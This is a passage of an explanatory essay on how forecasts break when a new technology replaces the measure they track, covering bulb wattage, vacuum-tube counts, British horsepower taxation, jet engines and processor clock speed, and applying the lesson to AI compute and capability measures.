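# When a new technology replaces the measure a forecast relies on: tube counts, horsepower, clock speed and AI compute

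## What does it mean for a progress measure to be replaced?

Technology forecasts usually start with a quantity that has risen steadily for years, such as the number of vacuum tubes in a computer, the horsepower of an engine or the clock speed of a processor. The forecaster extends the trend to predict what machines will be able to do in a decade or two. This works as long as the quantity and the ability rise together. A new technology that does the same job in a different way can end that relationship, so that ability keeps growing but the quantity reflects little of the growth. This has happened several times, and it matters for artificial intelligence because many AI forecasts rest on the amount of computation that goes into a model.

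Household light bulbs are a simple example. For decades, American manufacturers printed watts on the front of the package, and people used that number to choose a bulb. A watt measures how fast a bulb uses energy. Brightness has its own unit, the lumen. Shoppers could still judge brightness by watts because most bulbs worked by heating a filament until it glowed, and among filament bulbs more watts reliably meant more light.

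Compact fluorescent lamps and LEDs (light-emitting diodes) ended that. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sets the labelling rules in the United States, a traditional 60-watt filament bulb produces about 800 lumens, and an LED produces the same amount on about 9 watts. A buyer who judged brightness by watts would expect the LED to be very dim. The FTC says that new labels emphasised lumens instead of watts on the front of the package from 2012, because watts alone made it hard to compare old bulbs with efficient ones.

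### Terms and a simple model

Watts on a bulb package were a *progress measure*, a number people follow because they think it stands for what a technology can do. They were also a *component measure*, which counts the parts or inputs of a particular technology. Lumens are a *functional measure*, which describes the job done regardless of the technology used. The *conversion factor* is the amount of capability that one unit of a measure provides under a given technology, here about 13 lumens per watt for the 60-watt filament bulb and about 89 for the LED. *Substitution* is replacing one technology with another that does the same job differently.

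A simple equation covers most of what forecasters do with such numbers. Write C for capability, M for the measure and ln for the natural logarithm:

ln C = a + b × ln M

The logarithms turn growth by constant multiples into straight lines. The slope b shows how much C grows as M grows. If b = 1, doubling M doubles C, and if b is higher, doubling M more than doubles C. The constant a sets the level of C. A forecaster estimates a and b from past data, projects M, and calculates C.

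Filament bulbs fit this well. The Department of Energy tells shoppers to expect about 450 lumens from 40 watts, 800 from 60, 1,100 from 75 and 1,600 from 100, and the Lighting Research Center's *Lighting Patterns for Homes* adds a 25-watt bulb at 250 lumens. A least-squares line through those five bulbs has a slope of about 1.35 and a constant of about 1.15, and it matches each bulb's light output to within about 3%. On that line, doubling the watts gives roughly two and a half times the light.

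The same equation predicts about 62 lumens for the 9-watt LED, which actually produces 800. Nine watts is well below the smallest bulb in the data, so the 62 is itself an extrapolation, but no plausible filament bulb of that wattage comes anywhere near 800 lumens. The fit was sound for filament bulbs, but its constant and slope don't apply to the LED, which produces light without a hot filament.

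That miss can be measured in watts or in light, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The LED needs 6.7 times fewer watts than the filament line predicts for the same light, or gives about 13 times as much light for the same watts. The line's slope is 1.35, and 6.7 raised to that power is about 13. A forecast of dates uses the 6.7, which is the saving in the measure at a fixed level of capability.

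### Three ways of failing

A measure may stop growing while capability keeps improving by other means, as happened with processor clock speed from the mid-2000s. A forecaster who trusted the old trend would then make two mistakes, first expecting the measure to keep rising and later, once it had clearly stopped, expecting capability to stop improving too.

The measure may also stop applying. A computer made of transistors contains no vacuum tubes, so M in the equation is zero, and zero has no logarithm. This failure damages the old forecast more than a stall does, but everyone can see it.

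Watts failed as a measure of brightness because the conversion factor, the amount of light produced per watt, jumped with LEDs. An LED's wattage still measures the power it draws, just as it did for older bulbs. This kind of failure is the hardest to notice because a chart of the measure shows nothing wrong, and the jump is visible only when the measure is compared with a functional one. It is also the failure that matters most for AI forecasts, since almost any conceivable AI would use some computation and a forecaster could keep counting it after such a jump.

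The same event can look like a different failure depending on what a chart measures. The average wattage of bulbs sold would have fallen as LEDs spread, and a reader who treated watts as a measure of brightness would have concluded that homes were getting darker.

### How many years the forecast is off

The effect of a jump on a predicted date follows in a few lines. Suppose that a capability needs an amount N of the measure, that the measure stands at M₀ today, and that it grows g-fold a year. After t years it stands at M₀ × gᵗ. The capability arrives when that equals N, so

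t = ln(N / M₀) / ln g

Now let a new technology reach the same capability with k times less of the measure. The requirement drops from N to N / k, the arrival time becomes (ln(N / M₀) − ln k) / ln g, and the date moves forward by

ln k / ln g years

With k = 100, the shift is 3.3 years if the measure grows fourfold a year and 13.7 years if it grows by 40% a year. It doesn't depend on N, so it is the same for a capability that looked fifteen years away as for one that looked thirty years away. The new technology saves the time the measure would have taken to grow by a factor of 100 by itself, so the error is larger when growth is slow.

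Current growth rates for AI give a sense of how much replacing a measure can affect a forecast. Three of the rates below come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field. The fourfold and 1.4-fold rows are illustrative.

| What the forecast tracks | Growth per year | Shift if k = 10 | Shift if k = 100 | Shift if k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
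| Computation used to train leading language models | 5× | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Illustration, fast growth | 4× | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 17.3 years |
| Illustration, slow growth | 1.4× | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |

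Uncertainty about today's growth rate has little effect here. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training computation is 4× to 6× a year, which puts the k = 100 figure at 3.3 years for the slowest growth and 2.6 for the fastest. A lasting change in the rate would have a much larger effect. Training computation grows fivefold a year partly because developers spend more each year, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises about 3.5-fold annually. If budgets stopped growing, most of the remaining growth would have to come from cheaper chips, and the same hundredfold saving would equal closer to eleven years of growth than three.

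The formula gives the largest shift the saving can produce. The actual shift can be smaller because a capability cannot arrive before the technology that reduces what it requires, and people need time to adopt that technology. The saving can also exceed the growth that was still needed. If the measure grows by 40% a year and the capability looked five years off, the measure only had to grow by a factor of about 5.4, so a hundredfold saving brings the date forward by at most five years, rather than the 13.7 the formula gives. Finally, k is a single number only if the old and new technologies have the same slope. If the new one has a steeper slope, the saving grows with the level of capability, and a forecaster who measured k on easy tasks would underestimate it on hard ones.

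### Goodhart's law and full marks

Goodhart's law, often cited against metrics, describes a different problem from replacement. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after monetary measures stopped working once central banks adopted them as targets, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the law formally and distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

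Both forms of Goodhart's law arise from optimising for the measure, whereas a substitution can happen without any such optimisation. LEDs would have broken the link between wattage and brightness even if no manufacturer had ever cared about wattage. The two problems also tend to cause opposite forecasting errors. Under Goodhart's law, the measure rises but the capability behind it does not, so a forecaster expects too much. After a substitution, a forecaster who keeps using the old measure expects too little, because capability rises while that measure does not.

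AI also has many Goodhart problems, mostly with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists the usual causes: developers train on public data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to please its raters. The score then increasingly reflects this optimisation.

Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once scores reach their 100% limit. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach that ceiling, or saturate, within one to three years. On a chart, a saturated benchmark looks much like a stalled component measure, because both lines rise and then go flat. But the benchmark flattens because of its scoring limit, which can happen without any change of technology. Anyone can see a score approaching 100%, and the remedy is a harder test, whereas wattage has no such ceiling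 to serve as a warning.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model a benchmark score as σ(α × (C − D)), where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score rises with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far from that point the curve is nearly flat, so even large differences in capability barely change the score. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

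### The measures in use for AI

That equation also offers a way round saturation. If many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, applies the same method to continuously updated data. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The units are arbitrary and there is no maximum, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. ECI comes close to a functional measure, but it reduces many abilities to one number, and developers who game a benchmark also distort the index.

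The other common functional measure is the *time horizon*, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A GPT-5 agent, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

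A time horizon uses the hours humans need for a task as a scale of its difficulty. METR (2026) has tried to correct the mistaken reading, which the name invites, that it is the length of time an AI can work alone. The scale also has a limited range, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched ECI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

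On the input side, the basic unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Inference compute* is the computation the trained model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. A *compute-anchored forecast* estimates how much computation a capability needs and when that much will be available, so it relies on a component measure, as the bulb shopper did.

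In *pretraining*, one stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the last is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss is better. Averaging over all the tokens in the test text gives the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI developers should adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent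 acceleration in pretraining loss*, have already used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to examine whether progress is speeding up.

After pretraining, developers put the model through a *reinforcement learning stage*, rewarding it for good results such as a correct proof or working code. They use this stage to build *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Gains from reinforcement learning therefore raise capability at the same pretraining loss, which is a jump in the conversion factor.

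*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. If the scores are on the ECI scale, as their size suggests, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a cap on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, in which case the cap would help make pretraining a worse measure of capability.

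Compute has a similar problem, because a better training method gets more out of the same number of FLOP. Forecasters usually handle this with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an equation of the same form as the bulb equation, in which the logarithm of the time horizon equals a constant plus a slope times the logarithm of A × training compute, where A is the algorithmic multiplier. When log time horizon is plotted against log training compute, better algorithms raise the line without changing its slope.

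Whitfill and colleagues tested the straight-line part on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained using the same algorithms. After giving each family and benchmark its own constant, they found that a single slope shared by both families accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. This rose to about 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had split its compute between size and data. The fit spans about four orders of magnitude of compute. It is decent evidence, but they call it less than decisive because they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, the line bends a little at the top, and results from two families of similar language models don't establish what the slope would be for a different kind of AI.

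Their estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow roughly 17-fold a year. A forecast built on that trend already includes the usual algorithmic savings, so only savings beyond the trend should count towards k. This method works only if a better algorithm has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, however much compute the developer has.

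## What happened to vacuum-tube counts and horsepower?

A vacuum tube is built much like a filament bulb. A hot filament inside an airless glass envelope gives off electrons, and a small voltage on a metal grid turns their flow on or off, so the tube works as a fast electrical switch. The filament uses power whenever the machine is on, even if the tube is not switching, and it eventually burns out. An engineer could therefore roughly estimate a computer's electricity use, cooling needs and frequency of breakdowns from the number of tubes it contained.

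The usual standard of comparison was ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army during the Second World War. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Brief History of the ENIAC Computer*, ENIAC had 18,000 tubes, weighed 30 tons, filled a 1,500-square-foot room and used two 20-horsepower blowers for cooling. It drew about 150 kilowatts, or roughly 8.3 watts per tube if the tubes used all of it.

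Engineers also associated tubes with capability. ENIAC used about 550 tubes to hold each ten-digit number it was working on, so a machine of the same design with more tubes could handle more numbers at once. But a machine that did the same work with fewer tubes had a better design. In 1949 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch treated a large tube count as a sign of power in *The brain computing machine*, while the magazine Popular Mechanics saw progress in a small one.

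### Building a brain from tubes

Writing for electrical engineers, McCulloch described the brain as a computer with some ten billion relays, meaning elements that are either on or off. He wrote that a tube computer with that many relays would not fit in a large building and would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. He said ENIAC had "some 10,000 tubes", which was well under the real number, and that it had no more relays than a flatworm.

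The Niagara comparison underestimates the power needed. Ten billion tubes at ENIAC's 8.3 watts each would draw about 83 gigawatts. The river's natural flow of roughly 5,700 cubic metres a second, dropping about 50 metres, releases 2.8 gigawatts, so the machine would need about thirty Niagaras. At ENIAC's density, it would cover 30 square miles. ENIAC cost $400,000, and at the same cost per tube the machine would cost about $220 billion, or roughly four-fifths of US economic output in 1949.

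McCulloch also miscalculated the brain's power. He reasoned that the brain warms a pint of blood by one degree Fahrenheit every minute, about a quarter of a kilocalorie, and converted this to 2.4 watts instead of about 17. Even so, the tube machine would use nearly five billion times as much power as the brain.

Reliability would have been as bad. McCulloch reported John von Neumann's view that one malfunction every four hours was tolerable in a machine with a few thousand tubes. If a machine with 3,000 tubes malfunctioned at that rate, one with ten billion equally reliable tubes would malfunction about 230 times a second.

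The comparison is weak because it counts relays and ignores how fast they work. McCulloch himself estimated that nerve cells work at about a thousandth of the speed of vacuum tubes. If each tube could do the switching of a thousand nerve cells in turn, ten million tubes would be enough, and they would draw 83 megawatts, about 3% of Niagara's power. That understates the number of tubes needed, because the machine would also have to store the state of every cell while it processed the others, and because a single large nerve cell responds to combinations of as many as a thousand incoming connections. Still, a thousandfold difference in speed is a large omission, and a measure such as calculations per second would have included it.

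McCulloch's comparison was based on 1949 technology, and it is wrong only if read as a lasting limit. He said engineers could not hope to compete with nature until they could print a tube's electrodes on plastic with films one molecule thick between them. He also called the arrangement of electrodes on transistors the most exciting parallel at that moment, so he had a good idea of where the change might come from.

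Read that way, the forecast fails because its conversion factor, 8.3 watts per relay, no longer holds. Relays, in the sense of on-off elements, can still be counted, but each one now needs far less power. Phone processors passed ten billion transistors around 2020, and they run on a few watts. A forecaster who kept the old factor would have greatly underestimated how many relays a given amount of power could run. The relay count is also a poor measure of thinking, since nobody would call a phone from 2020 the equal of a brain. Later forecasters who used the brain to predict when AI would arrive mostly estimated the brain's computation instead of counting its parts.

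### The computer that would weigh only 1.5 tons

In March 1949, Popular Mechanics suggested that future computers might have only 1,000 tubes and weigh 1.5 tons, compared with ENIAC's 18,000 tubes and 30 tons. The Centre for Computing History's *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons* reproduces the full sentence. People often quote the forecast as a joke about computers that "may weigh no more than 1.5 tons".

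The forecast assumed that future computers would still use vacuum tubes. ENIAC weighed about 3.3 pounds per tube, including its frames, wiring and all other parts, and the future computer would weigh 3.0 pounds per tube. Nearly all of the predicted weight saving therefore comes from using fewer tubes rather than lighter parts.

The forecast was a reasonable, even cautious, extrapolation within the tube era. Tube counts were already falling because designers had found cheaper ways to store numbers, such as tanks of mercury that held them as sound waves. The Harvard Mark III, on the cover of Time in January 1950, had about 5,000 tubes and 2,000 relays, according to the Computer History Museum. A small experimental computer that ran at the University of Manchester in June 1948 had about 550 tubes and weighed around a ton, so it was below the forecast's figures for both tubes and weight before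 the forecast was published. By 1956 customers could buy the LGP-30, which had 113 tubes and weighed about 800 pounds.

Transistors then replaced the tubes. A transistor switches current inside a solid piece of semiconductor, so it has no filament to heat or burn out. Bell Labs made the first one in December 1947 and announced it in June 1948. In 1954 it completed TRADIC, a computer with about 700 transistors and some 10,000 diodes that occupied three cubic feet and ran on less than 100 watts. IBM's 7090, a transistor version of its tube-based 709, reached customers in 1959 and ran about six times as fast.

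Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, followed Jack Kilby's 1958 prototype. For ENIAC's fiftieth anniversary, a team at the University of Pennsylvania rebuilt the machine's design on a chip measuring about 7.4 by 5.3 millimetres, less than half a square centimetre. Smithsonian magazine recounts that J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, used to joke about seeing most of his life's work end up on a square centimetre of silicon.

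The tube count no longer applied, but weight was still a useful measure, and the forecast of 1.5 tons was far too high.

A careful forecaster in 1949 could have named the transistor as the likely replacement for the vacuum tube without knowing when it would be ready. In the University of Houston's *Fifty Years in the Future*, the engineer John Lienhard argues that predictions are extrapolations and cannot account for inventions that nobody has made yet, and he gives Kilby's circuit as an example. His argument applies less well to the transistor, which had been public for about nine months when the forecast appeared. McCulloch mentioned it in print three months after the forecast. But the transistors of 1949 were unreliable laboratory devices, and no one had built a computer from them.

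### Horsepower as a sales pitch and as a tax

Horsepower began as a way to describe steam engines in terms of the horses they replaced. In the late eighteenth century, James Watt found that an English workhorse could sustain 33,000 foot-pounds a minute for a reasonable length of time, according to Aircraft Systems Tech. This is equivalent to lifting 33,000 pounds by one foot every minute. A mill owner with ten horses at work could then estimate what size of steam engine to buy.

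Horsepower remained in use after engines replaced horses because it measures the rate of doing work, whatever does the work. It was a functional measure, though named after a component. A count of horses would still have misled a mill owner about an engine's value, because horses need rest. If each horse works eight hours a day, a ten-horsepower engine running around the clock replaces thirty horses.

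Britain later attached the word to a much poorer measure. In the early years of motoring the Royal Automobile Club (RAC) adopted a formula for rating car engines, with D for the diameter of a cylinder in inches, known as the bore, and n for the number of cylinders:

RAC horsepower = D² × n / 2.5

The formula leaves out the stroke, the distance the piston travels, so many people have taken it for a rule of thumb that happened to fit some early engines. Hodgson (1989), in *The RAC HP (horsepower) Rating*, shows that it follows from ordinary mechanics. Gas at an average pressure P pushes on a piston of area πD²/4. The piston moves at an average speed V, but in a four-stroke engine only one stroke in four delivers power. Friction then leaves a fraction e of that power at the crankshaft, so

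horsepower = n × e × P × (πD²/4) × (V/4) / 33,000

The RAC rating fixes e at 75%, P at 90 pounds per square inch and V at 1,000 feet a minute, then considered the fastest piston speed that kept wear acceptable. With those values, everything except D and n reduces to division by about 2.5. Stroke length does not affect the rating because an engine with a longer stroke would have to turn more slowly to keep its pistons at the same speed.

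Hodgson calculates the rating of a six-cylinder Armstrong Siddeley engine with a bore of 2.625 inches. Squaring the bore gives 6.89, multiplying by six gives 41.3, and dividing by 2.5 gives 16.5 horsepower, which the makers rounded up to 17. By the mid to late 1930s, designers accepted piston speeds of about 2,750 feet a minute, and engines reached mechanical efficiencies of 80 to 90%. Putting 2,750 and 85% into the longer formula, with the pressure unchanged, gives about 52 horsepower for the same bore and cylinders. Raising the pressure to 110 pounds per square inch gives about 63. These results agree with Hodgson's statement that good engines of the period produced three to four times their rating. Carmakers dealt with the gap by printing both numbers, as in "16/65" for a car with a 16-horsepower rating and 65 actual horsepower.

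Engineers had seen the problem by 1911, when a joint committee of the RAC, the carmakers and the Institution of Automobile Engineers reported on tests of more than a hundred engines, according to Commercial Motor's *The Rating of Petrol Engines*. Many of the engines had piston speeds well over 1,000 feet a minute, and a few reached about 2,000. The speeds tended to rise as the stroke grew longer relative to the bore. The committee proposed a new formula for the horsepower of each cylinder, 0.464 × (D + S) × (D − 1.18), where D is the bore and S is the stroke, both in inches. For a six-cylinder engine with the Armstrong Siddeley's bore and a 4.5-inch stroke, it gives about 29 horsepower instead of 16.5.

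The government nevertheless kept the old formula for taxing cars, and from 1921 it charged £1 a year per rated horsepower. Designers could lower the tax on a car by making the cylinders narrower, and could recover the lost volume with a longer stroke, which did not raise the tax. British engines became tall and narrow. At any given engine speed, a longer stroke means faster pistons and more wear. *Fiscal horsepower* describes small British cars that could not cope with sustained cruising at 60 miles an hour and were unreliable in export markets.

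Ford's Model T, by contrast, had four wide cylinders, which gave it a rating of about 22 horsepower, although it produced around 20. The tax made it more expensive to run than British rivals that sold for the same price. An engine like the Armstrong Siddeley's had a lower rating but produced more than twice as much power. In 1947 Britain replaced the horsepower tax on new cars with one based on engine volume, and it moved to a flat rate a year later.

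The RAC rating failed because the ratio of actual to rated horsepower gradually rose. One rated horsepower stood for about one actual horsepower at first and for three or four some thirty years later. That is growth of roughly 4% a year, too gradual to have looked like a break in any single year. Anyone who judged the progress of British engines by their ratings would have expected too little, and the tax made this worse by favouring engines with low ratings. Goodhart's law also applies when people have a strong reason to keep a measure low, as they do when it is a tax base, although the usual examples involve inflating it.

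### Why engineers rate jets in thrust

Jet engines created a harder problem, because even an accurate horsepower figure was no longer a fixed property of the engine. A piston engine turns a shaft, and an engineer can measure the shaft's power while the aircraft is standing still. A jet engine produces thrust, and its useful power is that thrust multiplied by the aircraft's speed. On a stationary aircraft it therefore produces no useful power, however large the thrust.

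One mile an hour is 88 feet a minute. One pound of thrust at that speed does 88 foot-pounds of work a minute, and Watt's unit is 33,000, so

horsepower = thrust in pounds × speed in miles per hour / 375

One pound of thrust therefore delivers one horsepower only at 375 miles an hour. The table compares a jet rated at 1,600 pounds of thrust, like the Rolls-Royce Welland of 1944, to a 1,600-horsepower piston engine whose propeller turns 80% of the shaft power into useful work. It holds the jet's thrust and the propeller's efficiency constant, although both are only roughly constant in flight.

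| Speed | Jet: useful horsepower | Jet: thrust | Piston engine: useful horsepower | Piston engine: thrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 mph | 427 | 1,600 lb | 1,280 | 4,800 lb |
| 200 mph | 853 | 1,600 lb | 1,280 | 2,400 lb |
| 300 mph | 1,280 | 1,600 lb | 1,280 | 1,600 lb |
| 400 mph | 1,707 | 1,600 lb | 1,280 | 1,200 lb |
| 500 mph | 2,133 | 1,600 lb | 1,280 | 960 lb |

Measured in horsepower, the same jet engine looks weak at 200 miles an hour and excellent at 500. Jets are therefore rated by thrust and piston engines by shaft power, because those are the measures that vary less with speed for each type.

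A jet engine has no single horsepower figure, because the figure depends on which power is measured and how fast the aircraft is flying. The British engineer Frank Whittle designed his first experimental engine for 1,240 pounds of static thrust. According to Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, its small turbine wheel had to deliver over 3,000 shaft horsepower, but that power went into driving the engine's own compressor. The engine's thrust would produce no horsepower while the aircraft stood on the runway, and 1,240 horsepower at 375 miles an hour if the thrust held up at that speed.

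*Gas Turbine Engine*, a 1946 New Zealand newspaper article, put the Derwent jet's power at the equivalent of 10,000 horsepower. A Derwent-powered Meteor had set a world speed record of 606 miles an hour in November 1945. Even at that speed, producing 10,000 horsepower would require about 6,200 pounds of thrust, far more than any Derwent then produced.

The dependence on speed also explains why a competent engineer could dismiss jets. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards studied jet propulsion for the Army's air service. According to a NASA history (2023), he concluded that at 250 miles an hour, about the top speed of aircraft at the time, a jet would burn roughly five times as much fuel as an engine and propeller. He also expected the machinery to be too heavy and complicated to fly, and advised against further research.

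Much of the jet's fuel penalty comes from the energy left in the air it throws backwards. The share of energy that becomes useful work is 2 / (1 + w/v), where w is the speed of the exhaust relative to the aircraft and v is the speed of flight. Whittle's design figures of 26 pounds of air a second and 1,240 pounds of thrust imply an exhaust speed of about 1,000 miles an hour. At that exhaust speed, the useful share is 40% at a flight speed of 250 miles an hour and 67% at 500. A propeller wastes less energy at low speed because it moves much more air much more slowly. Buckingham's own calculations showed the jet's disadvantage shrinking as flight speed rose. His verdict was sound for the aircraft of 1923 but became too pessimistic once aircraft flew twice as fast.

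Meanwhile, adding horsepower was becoming a less effective way to make aircraft faster. Air resistance grows with roughly the square of speed, so the power needed grows with roughly the cube. The slope is only about one third in the log equation used for bulbs, with speed as the capability and horsepower as the measure. Going from 350 to 500 miles an hour takes about twice the thrust but nearly three times the power. Propellers also lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which raises the power needed further. Designers responded with more cylinders, superchargers to compress thin air at altitude, and intercoolers to remove the resulting heat.

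Most engine experts expected this to continue. In 1933 Roy Fedden of the Bristol Aeroplane Company predicted in the title of an article that the next decade's aircraft engines would be "Advanced But Not Radical". He thought any radically different engine would probably appear in cars first. Hans von Ohain's jet engine first powered a flight in Germany in August 1939, six years after the article.

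A forecaster who tracked aircraft speed could have seen in 1935 that propellers were approaching a limit, even though horsepower was still rising. That year, leading aerodynamicists met in Rome to discuss flight near and beyond the speed of sound. Von Ohain said the conference should have frightened the engine makers, since no propeller aircraft could reach such speeds. The historian Edward Constant argued that this kind of aerodynamic insight drove the jet's inventors. But according to NASA's history, there is little evidence that it influenced either Whittle or von Ohain, who wanted a simple engine suited to flight and had no background in car engines. Whatever motivated the inventors, the conference would have been useful to a forecaster.

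### The gas turbine report of 1940

The clearest forecasting failure in this history used weight per horsepower. In 1938 a US naval officer sent home an enthusiastic report on Swiss gas turbines, engines in which burning fuel heats compressed air and the hot gas spins a turbine. The Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences to study their use in ships (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950, *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*). After almost two years, the Academy's committee recommended a naval development programme.

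The committee was much less hopeful about aircraft. SoftInWay's *Gas Turbine Technology in Aircraft Propulsion* (2015) quotes the committee's June 1940 judgement that the gas turbine was hardly feasible for airplanes, mainly because of weight. In the version of the report that historians usually quote, the committee put the weight of the piston engines of the day at about 1.1 pounds per horsepower and that of a gas turbine at no less than 13 to 15 pounds.

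The first British jet aircraft flew eleven months later. Its Whittle engine weighed 623 pounds and produced 850 pounds of thrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), and the aircraft reached 334 miles an hour at 5,000 feet. The formula above converts that to about 757 horsepower, or 0.8 pounds per horsepower. The Welland weighed 850 pounds and drove the twin-engined Meteor at 410 miles an hour, which gives about 0.5 pounds per horsepower. These figures are slightly too favorable to the jets because they use thrust measured on the ground. Even so, they imply that the committee's minimum was too high by a factor of between 16 and 31. Von Ohain's engine had flown in secret ten months before the report.

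Part of the explanation is that the committee was thinking about ships and applied their weight per horsepower to aircraft. Simpson and Sawyer put the steam machinery of a destroyer at 16 pounds per horsepower. Even in 1950, they write, a gas turbine meant to match its fuel economy would need heat exchangers that made it nearly as heavy. A minimum of 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower looks sensible for that sort of engine. But an aircraft engine needed to last only 500 hours and could do without the heat exchangers. Simpson and Sawyer considered 2 pounds per horsepower a conservative figure for short-lived turbines derived from aircraft engines.

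The demand for shaft power made things worse. Kings Norton explains in *A Wrack Behind* that before Whittle, engineers had regarded the gas turbine as a machine for turning a shaft. Such a machine has little power left for the shaft, because its compressor uses most of what its turbine produces. Materials could withstand only so much heat, which limited the turbine's output, and this was the main argument against the gas turbine.

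The surplus is very sensitive to the compressor's efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that perfect compression takes 100 units of work and perfect expansion returns 200. With a turbine that is 80% efficient, the engine gets 160 units back. A compressor at 65% efficiency uses 154 and leaves 6. At 80% it uses 125 and leaves 35, nearly six times as much. The two compressor efficiencies come from Whittle, who designed for 80% when the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65%. His critics were partly right, since the compressor fell well short of his target in the first tests in 1937. But anyone who extrapolated from the poor output of existing gas turbines was extrapolating a small difference between two large numbers, which can grow very quickly.

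Whittle also saw that flight made the task easier. Cold air at high altitude improves the ratio of the work the engine produces to the work it consumes, and the aircraft's forward motion provides some of the compression. In a jet, the turbine only has to drive the compressor, so the rest of the expansion can push the aircraft directly, without turbine losses. A figure in pounds per shaft horsepower from an industrial or naval turbine doesn't account for these advantages.

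People still used horsepower after the jet engine had been shown to work. In October 1941 General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army's air forces, wrote that it would be much easier to reach 4,000 to 5,000 horsepower with jets and gas turbines than with conventional engines. He had seen Whittle's engine and arranged for General Electric to copy it. In the same letter, which NASA quotes, he recalled being told in England that April that piston engines would disappear from fighters within ten years and from all aircraft within another five. Arnold had heard too many such promises in thirty years of aviation, and he called himself enthusiastic but "not super-enthusiastic". The prediction about fighters was roughly right, but the one about all aircraft was too optimistic, since most airliners still had piston engines in 1956 and many light aircraft have them today.

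## What happened when processor clock speed stopped rising?

In the 1990s, people who wanted a faster computer looked at its clock speed, much as car buyers looked at horsepower. A processor's clock is an electrical signal that switches on and off at a steady rate, and each cycle moves the instructions in progress forward by one step. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second, in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). A processor's speed also depends on how much it gets done in each cycle:

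instructions per second = clock speed × instructions per cycle

In logarithms, this is the bulb equation with a slope of 1 and a constant equal to the logarithm of instructions per cycle. Clock speed is therefore a good measure of progress as long as instructions per cycle stay the same or rise smoothly.

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740,000 cycles a second and completed 60,000 instructions a second, or about one every twelve cycles. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), which describes a Stanford database of 790 processors, reports that processors four decades later had more than four million times the 4004's performance. A 3 GHz clock accounts for a factor of about 4,000, and the remaining factor of about 1,000 came from doing more in each cycle.

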